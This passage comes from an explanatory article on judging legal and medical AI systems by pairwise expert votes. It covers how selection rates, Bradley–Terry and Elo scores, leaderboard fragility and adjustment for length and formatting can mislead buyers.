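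Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the scores of unadapted general models have risen from about 60% to 90% since 2024. These are benchmark scores rather than votes, and the first Harvey system on the benchmark may not have included the case-law model, so they don't show that a current general model would win if the vote were repeated. But GPT-4 is no longer a sensible comparison, and a buyer should give the 97% result almost no weight.

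Harvey also observed that experts' preferences increasingly depended on tone, style and structure, because the models were converging on the right answers. A vote between two legal AI systems today may therefore be a weaker measure of their legal ability than the 2024 vote was.

### LearnLM's 31%

In December 2024, Google published results for LearnLM, a version of its general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in teaching. *LearnLM* (2024) reports that experts preferred it with "average preference strengths" of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Tech & Learning article, *Google's New AI Tutor LearnLM Is Trained On Learning Science*, repeated these figures as the amounts by which experts preferred LearnLM, without explaining the scale.

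Google's figures for LearnLM are average expert ratings, not selection rates. People with tutoring experience role-played students in 49 scenarios, holding one conversation with LearnLM and another with a rival. Other experts then read both conversations and compared the tutors on a seven-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

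If a preference strength of 100% means that every expert found LearnLM much better, then 31% equals 0.93 of a point on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, experts found LearnLM slightly better than GPT-4o. The average alone doesn't show how often they chose it. Each invented set of 100 ratings in the table has a preference strength of 31%.

| LearnLM's ratings | Ties | LearnLM's share of decisive votes |
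|---|---|---|
| 93 slightly better, none worse | 7 | 100% |
| 65 much better, 34 much worse | 1 | 66% |
| 48 much better, 51 slightly worse | 1 | 48% |

Average preference strength can differ widely from the share of votes a model wins. In a smaller Google test on medical education, nine physicians who teach compared LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average preference strength for better tutoring was only 6.1%, but LearnLM won a clear majority of choices when the analysts ignored preference strength. Reading 6.1% as a margin of votes would seriously underestimate how often the physicians chose LearnLM.

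The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is unusually informative about specialisation because Google adapted that model to make LearnLM, and both received the same instructions and teaching materials. The reviewers' preference so reflects the training in teaching fairly directly. However, the people who had role-played the students showed no substantial preference between the two.

Because each expert judged several conversations, Google used a hierarchical model with separate terms for experts and scenarios. Its uncertainty intervals account for repeated judgments, unlike those in many vendor tests.

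Google later added LearnLM's teaching data to its main, general-purpose Gemini models. In the 2025 arena, Google's LearnLM team reported selection rates instead of average strengths. Experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups, excluding ties. Its rate ranged from 61% against ChatGPT-4o, the version then running in the ChatGPT app, to 82% against an older GPT-4o. The overall figure therefore depends on which rivals Google included. The simple average of its rates against the four rivals is about 72%, and it would fall to 69% without the older GPT-4o.

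The result also depends on whose preferences count. Educators who played the students ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, but experts who read the conversations afterwards preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

Neither group's votes measured what real students had learned. Google Cloud describes a later trial that measured learning, and its result is more useful to a school than any of the preference figures. Students who had brief sessions with LearnLM had a success rate 5.5 percentage points higher on new problems from later topics than students who had only human tutors.

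### What a selection rate leaves out

A selection rate doesn't measure how strongly voters preferred the winning response, as the LearnLM example shows. If the ballot recorded that strength, the tester can publish the number of votes at each grade. From an average alone, readers can't tell a small, consistent advantage from a mixture of large wins and large losses.

Rare but severe errors also have almost no effect on a selection rate. Suppose the medical product gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions, and the clinicians notice every one and vote against it. This can lower its share of all votes by at most one percentage point, which is far less than the margin of error for a sample of 200 votes. A sample of 200 answers would also have a 13% chance of containing no dangerous answer.

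Even a separate safety check that finds no severe errors may therefore provide little reassurance. If the check covers n answers, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 answers, that is 15 in every thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 answers with no severe errors. Few panels of clinicians will read that many, so a hospital may have to concentrate on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those about doses for children.

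An overall rate also conceals variation between tasks and between opponents. In CLEVER, a hospital that mainly wanted summaries of patients' records would have had a reason to choose the small medical model. A hospital whose doctors asked general medical questions would have had much less reason, because the model's advantage in clinical relevance disappeared on those questions. In the law professors' study, Gemini won about 76% of its votes against professors on average, but it did not outperform one of the professors.

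Breaking the results down by task leaves fewer votes for each task. If the tester divides the 200 clinicians' votes equally among four tasks, each will have only about 38 decisive votes and a margin of error of about 16 points. Making more comparisons also makes it more likely that a system will appear to win by chance. Four tasks and three qualities make twelve comparisons. If two systems were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one appeared significant.

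The tester should therefore decide before the vote which tasks are important enough to report separately, and collect enough votes for each. To detect a true share of 55% on each of four tasks, the tester would need about 3,100 independent decisive votes in total, four times as many as for the overall result alone.

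## Ranking several systems: Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

A law firm choosing among five AI systems has up to ten selection rates to compare, one for each pair. These rates may not give a clear order, and some pairs may have few votes or none. A ranking model replaces the rates with five scores on a common scale, and the gap between any two scores predicts how often one system would beat the other.

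### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive number, s, for its strength. The probability that system A beats system B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If a legal product has a strength of 3 and a general-purpose model a strength of 2, the formula predicts that the product will win 3/5, or 60%, of decisive votes. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same prediction.

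The formula can also estimate the result of a match-up that nobody voted on. Suppose the legal product beats one general model 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that model beats a second general model at the same odds. The product should then beat the second model at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time.

Software fits the strengths by looking for the values that make the observed votes most probable. It can start by giving every system the same strength and then compare the predictions with the results. It raises the strength of any system that won more votes than predicted and lowers the strength of any that won fewer. It repeats this until each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Even then, the predictions for individual match-ups may be wrong.

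Most leaderboards convert strengths to the Elo scale, on which a system's rating is R = 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A 31-point lead therefore predicts a win in about 54% of decisive votes. The reverse conversion is

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)),

where p is A's share of decisive votes. A selection rate of 70% corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points.

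| Lead in Elo points | Predicted share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 31 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 147 | 70% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The constant is arbitrary, so a score of 1500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a score of 1500 on another. Scores within a leaderboard can also be close together. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena in early May 2026. It gives the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but the formula gives 57%.

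Chess federations update Elo ratings after each game, which gives recent games more weight. Arena originally did the same with votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena now fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once and uses Elo only as a scale. The ratings of the twelve models on MedArena are also scores of this kind. An analyst can add terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, as the next section explains.

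The basic formula allows only wins and losses, so analysts need a rule for ties. They can drop them or count each as half a win for both sides. In the earlier example of 200 votes, clinicians chose the medical product 90 times and the general model 60 times, with 50 ties. Dropping the ties puts the product 70 points ahead, and splitting them puts it 53 points ahead. With 850 ties instead of 50, the lead would still be 70 points under the first rule but only 10 under the second. *EmoPrefer* uses a third method, a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate parameter for ties, which predicts how often voters will have no preference.

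### Harvey's BigLaw Bench: Arena

Harvey began publishing scores of this kind in November 2025. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a monthly test that usually compares five to ten systems. These include Harvey's products and prototypes, general-purpose models and sometimes people. They answer hundreds of legal tasks supplied by Harvey's lawyers and client partners. Lawyers then compare the answers in pairs, choose one or record no preference, and explain why. Three to ten lawyers review each pair, producing tens of thousands of votes a month. De la Roche doesn't say whether the lawyers know which system wrote each answer, so the votes may not be blind.

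The post gives the results of six match-ups between four unnamed systems in September. Harvey's Elo scores were 1500 for Model D, 1469 for C, 1467 for A and 1294 for B. The last column of the table is calculated from those scores using the Elo formula.

| Match-up | Winner's observed share | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| D against C | 57.39% | 54.45% |
| D against A | 54.01% | 54.73% |
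| D against B | 73.87% | 76.60% |
| C against A | 57.29% | 50.29% |
| C against B | 70.27% | 73.25% |
| A against B | 79.27% | 73.02% |

D won all its match-ups and B lost all of its own, so the scores correctly rank D first and B last. The prediction for D against C is about 3 percentage points too low. The prediction for C against A is 7 points too low, because C and A have almost the same score even though lawyers clearly preferred C in direct comparisons.

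The discrepancy arises because A beat model B by a wider margin than C did, which made up for A's loss to C. Averaged over their three opponents, A won 56.0% of votes and C won 56.7%, and the fit depends on those totals. If Harvey had left B out of the test, the same votes between the other three would have put C about 26 points ahead of A instead of 2.

De la Roche concludes that the results for A and C don't show which of them lawyers would prefer. A firm choosing between those two should give more weight to the direct votes, which favour C. How much more depends on the number of votes, which the post doesn't give for September. With 500 independent votes per match-up, the number in the post's example of a typical test, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a 3-point miss but probably not a 7-point one. Because the same lawyers vote repeatedly,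 the real uncertainty is larger.

#### The 70% claim

In a later round, Harvey tested a new version of its Assistant, built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5. De la Roche reports that lawyers preferred its answers in 70% of comparisons with Claude 4.5, a lead of about 147 Elo points. They preferred the answers of an older version, built mainly on GPT-4.1, in more than 59% of comparisons with Claude 4.5. The new Assistant also scored well above GPT-5 used on its own.

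Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* extends the claim to generic models in general, stating that the scores suggest lawyers prefer Assistant to them more than 70% of the time. It also lists "preference rates" for other Harvey products that match the Elo formula's output to two decimal places. For example, the 72.34% for Harvey's Australian legal research system against GPT-5 is what the formula gives for their 167-point gap. These rates are therefore predictions rather than counts of votes, and the September results show that such predictions can be off by several percentage points.

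The comparison with GPT-5 tests the instructions, legal sources and tools that Harvey adds to a general-purpose model, rather than legal training. Harvey also runs the test, supplies many of the tasks and uses the lawyers' comments to improve its products. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did not have this advantage, and newer models have since replaced both.

The value of the product layer varied greatly between tasks. On questions about EDGAR, the US database of company filings, Harvey's search tool initially scored 1500 and GPT-5 with web search 1488, practically a tie. Short answers that lawyers wrote from primary sources scored 1651. Harvey rebuilt the tool with those answers as its standard, and the new version scored 1695, against 1689 for the lawyers and 1488 for GPT-5.

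Harvey reports that customers notice a clear difference only when the score gap between two systems reaches about 150 to 200 points. Below that, some lawyers prefer one system and others notice no difference. At about 400 points, customers usually find the systems fundamentally different.

#### Why the lawyers preferred an answer

Harvey's staff sort the lawyers' explanations into four main categories: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. They record the strongest reason in each comment and any others it mentions. For example, if a lawyer praises an answer's citations and its bold headings, the staff might label the comment as mainly about trust and partly about presentation.

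The new Assistant was the first system that voters preferred mainly for its intelligence, which de la Roche attributes to its more extensive tools. Deep research models, which write very long and detailed answers, usually lost on overall preference but did well on intelligence. Their Elo scores alone would not have shown that strength.

A system with a high score can also have a serious weakness. When Harvey compared versions of Vault, its tool for extracting information from sets of documents, the version with the highest Elo score had valid citations only 62% of the time. The runner-up, 54 points behind, had valid citations 97% of the time. A firm that relies on the citations would be better off with the runner-up.

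### When an overall score hides a reversal

Suppose lawyers cast 1,000 decisive votes between a legal product and a general-purpose model. Most of the questions concern contracts, where the legal product is better, and the rest concern litigation, where it is worse.

| Type of work | Votes for the legal product | Votes for the general model | Legal product's share | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
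| Contracts | 490 | 210 | 70% | +147 |
| Litigation | 120 | 180 | 40% | −70 |
| Overall | 610 | 390 | 61% | +78 |

A litigation firm that saw only the overall score would expect its lawyers to prefer the product 61% of the time, but they would do so only 40% of the time. A different mix of questions could also change the overall winner, as in the earlier example of lookups and difficult cases.

Reversals like this occur in Arena's votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 136,000 votes from 2025 by topic and ranked the models by win rate. None of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. About 30% of the questions concerned programming and software, so they carry a lot of weight in the overall ranking.

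Language also affects how models rank. Moondra and colleagues found that Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but last of 52 on questions in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of that gap could be due to chance, because they calculated rankings for groups with as few as 50 votes, and small samples tend to produce extreme scores.

Small samples are also a problem when models are ranked by task. When *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared ten models by type of question, many of the apparent differences were not statistically meaningful. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) offers a compromise between one overall ranking and many small ones. Its scores depend on the text of the question, so votes on one question can help estimate the scores for similar questions.

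Certera, a voting site for legal professionals, opened in July 2026 without separate scores for each area of law. Percipient, the legal services company behind it, checks voters' credentials and hides the models' names until after the vote. According to LawSites' *Percipient Launches Certera.AI, a Blind Head-to-Head Testing Ground for Legal AI* (2026), the site had 55 general-purpose models and no specialised products, although its founder planned to invite legal AI companies to take part. The early scores combine lawyers' votes with results from bar exam questions, citation checks and yes-or-no questions about case law, and a reader can't tell how much the votes and the tests each contributed.

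### Cycles, pairings and the pool of opponents

No set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose lawyers prefer a case-law product to a general chatbot because of its citations, the chatbot to a drafting tool because of its detail, and the drafting tool to the case-law product because it is easier to read. If the preferred system wins 60% of the votes in each match-up, all three have the same total and therefore the same score. The formula then predicts an even split in every match-up instead of the actual 60–40. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

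Cycles in Arena's data seem to be real but minor. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models and found that 4.2% of the pattern in the results was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The best system can still be clear when there is a cycle lower in the ranking. In early Arena votes analysed in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the results as a whole didn't fit a single consistent order.

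A ranking can be misleading even when there is no cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, A wins 60% of its votes against both B and C, while B wins 88% of its votes against C. A should come first, because voters prefer it to both B and C. But with equal numbers of votes in each match-up, B averages 64% and A 60%, and the Bradley–Terry model puts B about 20 points ahead. A specialised product could lose first place this way to a general model that is especially good at beating a weak third system.

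The order in this example also depends on how often each pair meets. If voters had compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the same percentages would have put A first. Arena tends to show similarly ranked models together, so some pairs get more votes than others. Moondra and colleagues correct for this by giving votes on rarely compared pairs more weight. That makes the scores depend less on how often each pair meets, but it wouldn't fix the order in this example, because B comes first when all pairs have equal weight. Publishing the direct result of every match-up alongside the scores would let readers see that A beat B.

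Adding or removing systems can also change how the others rank. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed one frequently compared model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Twenty-eight other models changed places, one by ten places. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding whole families of models caused smaller shifts, of one to four places, though randomly removing the same number of votes could account for part of these shifts. A vendor that chooses which systems its product is compared with can therefore influence the product's rank without changing any votes.

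### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In the same set of 57,477 votes, removing two, or about 0.003%, changed the leader. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

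Both models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4, and in the two deleted votes one of them had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on scores. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up. Some upsets may be voters' mistakes. "Maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", said Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Careless votes seem to be common enough to matter. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 Arena questions that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and people still chose a winner in 79% of those votes.

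Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Their result therefore shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, not that the ranking as a whole is arbitrary. A reader who looked only at first place would have overestimated the difference between them.

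Confidence intervals make near-ties easier to see. Under the interval-based method that Huang and colleagues tested, one model ranks below another only if their intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. With this method, changing which models were in first place took 29 deleted votes instead of two, but 29 is still only 0.05% of the total. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, and changing it would presumably take many more deletions, unless the leaders are again almost level.

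The follow-up by Oyarhoseini and colleagues largely confirms the finding. To change the leader in the same data, they needed to delete five votes or switch only three from one model to the other. They also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across seven sets of comparisons, including two from sport.

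MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required deleting 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that this stability came from the expert voters and well-chosen questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly stable when an AI judge voted on the questions. Changing the top model then required deleting 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%). MT-bench also compared only six models, and a clear gap between the top two would make any ranking harder to overturn.

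A tester can check how fragile a ranking is by repeating the analysis in several reasonable ways. *DashArena* (2026), which ranked eight models on building data dashboards, did this with votes from an AI judge. Two other ranking methods produced the same order as Bradley–Terry. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose intervals overlapped, and leaving out any one topic moved no model by more than two places.

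## Length and formatting: how much they sway votes and how to adjust

None of those checks would show whether a system won because its answers were better or because they were longer and more neatly laid out. Length, bold text, lists and headings are presentation features, which are surface properties of an answer that software can count. They matter when testing a specialised product because it usually has its own style of answering, which voters may like or dislike regardless of the content.

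Longer answers tended to win more votes in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which covers a platform where people compare two models in the middle of an ordinary conversation. The left-hand answer won 67% of votes when it was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with ties included in the total. Some of that gap may reflect quality, since the models that write the most could also be the better ones.

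### From longer summaries to style control

Researchers noticed the preference for longer text before chatbots became popular. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues used people's preferences to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. Its summaries were longer than the human-written ones they were compared with, and adjusting for length reduced the model's lead but didn't eliminate it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers also tended to win in the preference data that developers use to train chatbots.

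AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model acts as the judge, had the same problem, since a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) added a length term to a regression on the judge's choices, then calculated how often each model would have won if both answers had been equally long. This raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although Arena's own ranking did not yet adjust for length.

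LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the idea to human votes that August, under the name style control. It added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each difference is relative:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B).

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is 0.33.

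Length had by far the largest coefficient. With each ratio measured in standard deviations, it was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. These coefficients are in log-odds, so an increase of one standard deviation in the length ratio was associated with e^0.249 = 1.28 times the odds of winning. That would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the three formatting coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting and these coefficients then included some of the association with length.

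The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI later found that length was similarly dominant on its own site. Eight of its 13 models had the same rank whether it adjusted for length alone or for length, formatting and loading time together.

Arena still uses style control, and publishes rankings with and without it for text, vision, search and documents. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the style coefficients for text had stayed fairly stable up to July 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also tested adding the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Testers can apply style control to their own votes with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which provides the ranking code and a worked example.

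According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made an exception for search in August 2025 by making the unadjusted ranking the default, because response style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. Some medical and legal products also retrieve and cite sources, so an adjustment developed for chat may not suit them either.

### What 137,293 French votes show

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) extended the analysis to more features, using 137,293 decisive French-language votes from compar:IA. Their formatting analysis covers 137,113 of these votes, on 116 models. A second analysis adds length and language, and covers the 127,092 votes with every measurement. They measured only the text visible when the user voted, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

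Their model is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths in log-odds. For each feature f, Δ_f is the amount in A's answer minus the amount in B's, in standard deviations, and γ_f is the estimated association between that difference and the vote. If the two answers match on every feature, the sum is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The adjusted strengths therefore predict which model would win if presentation were equal.

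The table gives the increase in a model's odds of winning for one extra standard deviation of each feature. The last column, calculated from the one before it, converts that increase into the model's share of votes against an otherwise evenly matched opponent.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too | Share of votes in an even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 52.6% |
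| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% | 53.9% |

An 11% rise in odds adds much less than 11 percentage points to an answer's share of votes. An even match has odds of 1 to 1, so an 11% rise gives 1.11 to 1, or 1.11/2.11 = 52.6% of votes, a lead of about 18 Elo points. The effects of different features multiply. In an otherwise even match, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in bold text, headings, lists and length has odds of 1.11 × 1.068 × 1.017 × 1.083 = 1.31, or about 57% of votes.

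The estimates shrink from left to right because the features usually occur together. Once the model includes length and vocabulary, lists have almost no separate association with votes. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether formatting features work in combination, such as whether bold text matters more under headings, and found no significant combination after correcting for the number of tests.

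Their measure of vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in each run of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It had almost no correlation with length, and its association with winning remained when they left out common function words (11.7%) or capitalised words (13.3%). The measure may partly reflect how specific an answer is, because an answer that names particular drugs or statutes also uses more distinct words than one that repeats generalities. The association therefore doesn't establish that voters enjoy a rich vocabulary.

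The 8.3% for length probably understates its importance. The model also included the number of different words divided by the total, which falls automatically as an answer gets longer and so absorbed some of the association with length. Length also mattered more between short answers. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds when answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% when they were longer. A test of quick drug lookups may therefore be more sensitive to length than a test of difficult cases.

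These figures can't be compared directly with LMSYS's 2024 Arena figures, in which length had a much larger effect than bold text. LMSYS used relative differences instead of raw ones, did not measure vocabulary, and studied older models with different voters.

#### Subjects, conversations and position

Bold text had a stronger association with winning in law (43.9%) and health (36.0%) than across all subjects (22.3%), in an analysis that did not adjust for length. In an even match, the law and health figures correspond to about 59% and 58% of votes. This is only a weak warning for anyone comparing legal or medical products, because the estimates for single subjects are imprecise and the voters were members of the public. Termignon and colleagues report that schools and universities use the site widely, so many voters may have been students.

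The association also depended on the task. It was strong for requests for advice (38.9%) and summaries (34.7%), but negative and not significant for translation. Code blocks were associated with more votes on programming questions and fewer on writing tasks, which explains why the overall association was small.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. Controlling for the other features, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. People may rely less on layout once they have seen how each model responds to a follow-up. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or been more careful readers from the start.

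Position made no detectable difference. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of decisive votes, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the published data as balanced by construction, so this is a weak test of whether people favour the answer they read first. Arena turns 10% of direct chats with a single model into blind votes, and in May 2026 it reported that voters in those chats did favour the left-hand answer. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for this, which a tester who randomises the order does not need.

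#### What happened to the ranking

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies its own style control by default. In July 2026, that control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Adjusting for formatting reversed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of the pairings that people voted on, so changes in rank make the adjustment look more powerful than it is. The model with formatting terms correctly classified 63.5% of votes, and adding length and language raised this to 64.2%.

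Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjustment brought the ranking closer to the results of tests that don't use votes. The table gives some of the rank correlations. The adjusted ranking puts a well-regarded model first, but they point out that this can't validate it, because the expectation that the model should lead comes from other evaluations and prior beliefs.

| Outside ranking | Models matched | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
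|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a broad measure of capability) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LMArena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| LMArena, style-controlled | 49 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks and slightly raised it with all four versions of LMArena's ranking. None of these changes was statistically clear. The seven decreases are not independent, because they all depend on the same votes and largely on the same models. Adjusting for everything lowered the correlation with six of the seven benchmarks and raised it only with a programming test for which ten models could be matched.

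The comparison doesn't support the claim that adjusted rankings measure capability better, but it doesn't show that they measure it worse either. The Epoch index had no matching entry for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, the models that moved most on the live site. Science and programming benchmarks also don't fully measure how well models give the advice and explanations that people ask for on compar:IA.

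### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of presentation experimentally in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They focused mainly on AI judges and on reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, but also collected human votes for comparison. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrite each answer to make it longer without changing anything else.

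A model asked to lengthen a text may also change its tone or correct its grammar, so comparing the longer version with the original would not isolate the effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o shorten the longer version again and compared the two rewrites, which were more likely to share these side effects because GPT-4o had edited both. They made pairs with more and less structure, such as lists, in a similar way.

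Three people recruited through Prolific judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided the result. Among pairs with a clear majority, the longer version won 33.7% of the 89 length comparisons (95% interval roughly 25% to 44%), and the more structured version won about 90% of the 95 structure comparisons (95% interval roughly 82% to 94%).

Taking the majority of three votes exaggerates individual preferences. If each person had the same chance of choosing the longer version in every pair, a chance of about 39% would be enough for the longer version to win the majority vote in 33.7% of pairs. The corresponding chance for structure is about 80%. In the length comparisons, all three people agreed on only about one pair in six, so many individual votes went against the tendency to choose the shorter version.

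The appendix also repeats the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, so readers can't check exactly how the researchers made the less structured versions behind the structure result.

#### Why an experiment can show a cause

In ordinary votes, a hidden factor can make an answer both longer and better. A model that knows more about a heart drug may give a longer and more useful answer about it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step adds length and may also improve the answer. A regression without a measure of knowledge or reasoning will attribute some of their benefit to length.

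Giving each model its own strength, as Zilinskas and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. It removes differences that hold across all of a model's answers. Bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning without the strengths and 11.0% higher odds with them. But a model's answers also vary in quality from one question to the next, and their length or formatting may vary with that quality.

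Both versions in the experiment are meant to contain the same facts, so the votes measure the effect of the rewriting, not differences in knowledge. The conclusion depends on how well the rewriting was done, because a version with clearer lists may also have a clearer order of ideas.

The experiment also shows the effect of layout when voters have little else to choose between, so even a weak liking for lists can decide nearly every vote. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined ordinary preference data, where answers differed in content too. There, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to a contest like AmyloGPT's against cardiologists, where one side used lists in most answers and the other in very few, but the facts and reasoning also differed.

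### Padding and completeness

Longer answers tend to win ordinary votes, yet people in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiment usually rejected them. Both results make sense if longer answers win votes mainly when the extra length adds useful content. In one example from the paper, lengthening turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". Lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, often switched to the weaker legal text after researchers lengthened it, though the added text may have had some substance.

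Style control has a single coefficient for length, so it adjusts for padding and useful detail in the same way. For example, a pharmacist might ask two systems for the dose of an antibiotic and get one answer of 150 words and another of 250. The extra 100 words might give the lower dose for patients with poor kidney function, or they might restate the question and recommend consulting a doctor.

If 100 words of useful detail raise the odds of winning by 40%, 100 words of padding have no effect, and long answers are equally likely to contain either, the regression will estimate an increase of about 18% per 100 words. The adjustment then removes that 18% from both kinds of answer. This penalises a system that pads its answers, even though the padding gave it no advantage, and removes nearly half the advantage that a more complete system earned.

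Formatting has the same ambiguity. Headings may help a nurse find the maximum dose quickly, or may only make a weak answer look organised. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher unadjusted ratings used more bold text, lists and headings on average (a correlation of 0.60). Better models may organise their answers more clearly, or the formatting itself may have raised their ratings. After adjustment, ratings fell most for the models that used the most formatting, but the adjustment formula would produce that pattern under either explanation.

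An adjusted score estimates how people would vote if presentation were equal. The adjustment may also remove some of what made an answer useful, so the score should not be described as a measure of substance or underlying ability. Scale AI says its controls help measure "core model capabilities", and LMSYS used similar language while acknowledging that length and quality may be related. Zilinskas and colleagues are more careful, and warn against reading the adjusted strength as pure skill.

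### When there are only two systems

Most hospitals and law firms compare two systems, which makes adjustment harder still. With two systems, the formula for length becomes

log-odds that the product wins = β + γ × (extra words),

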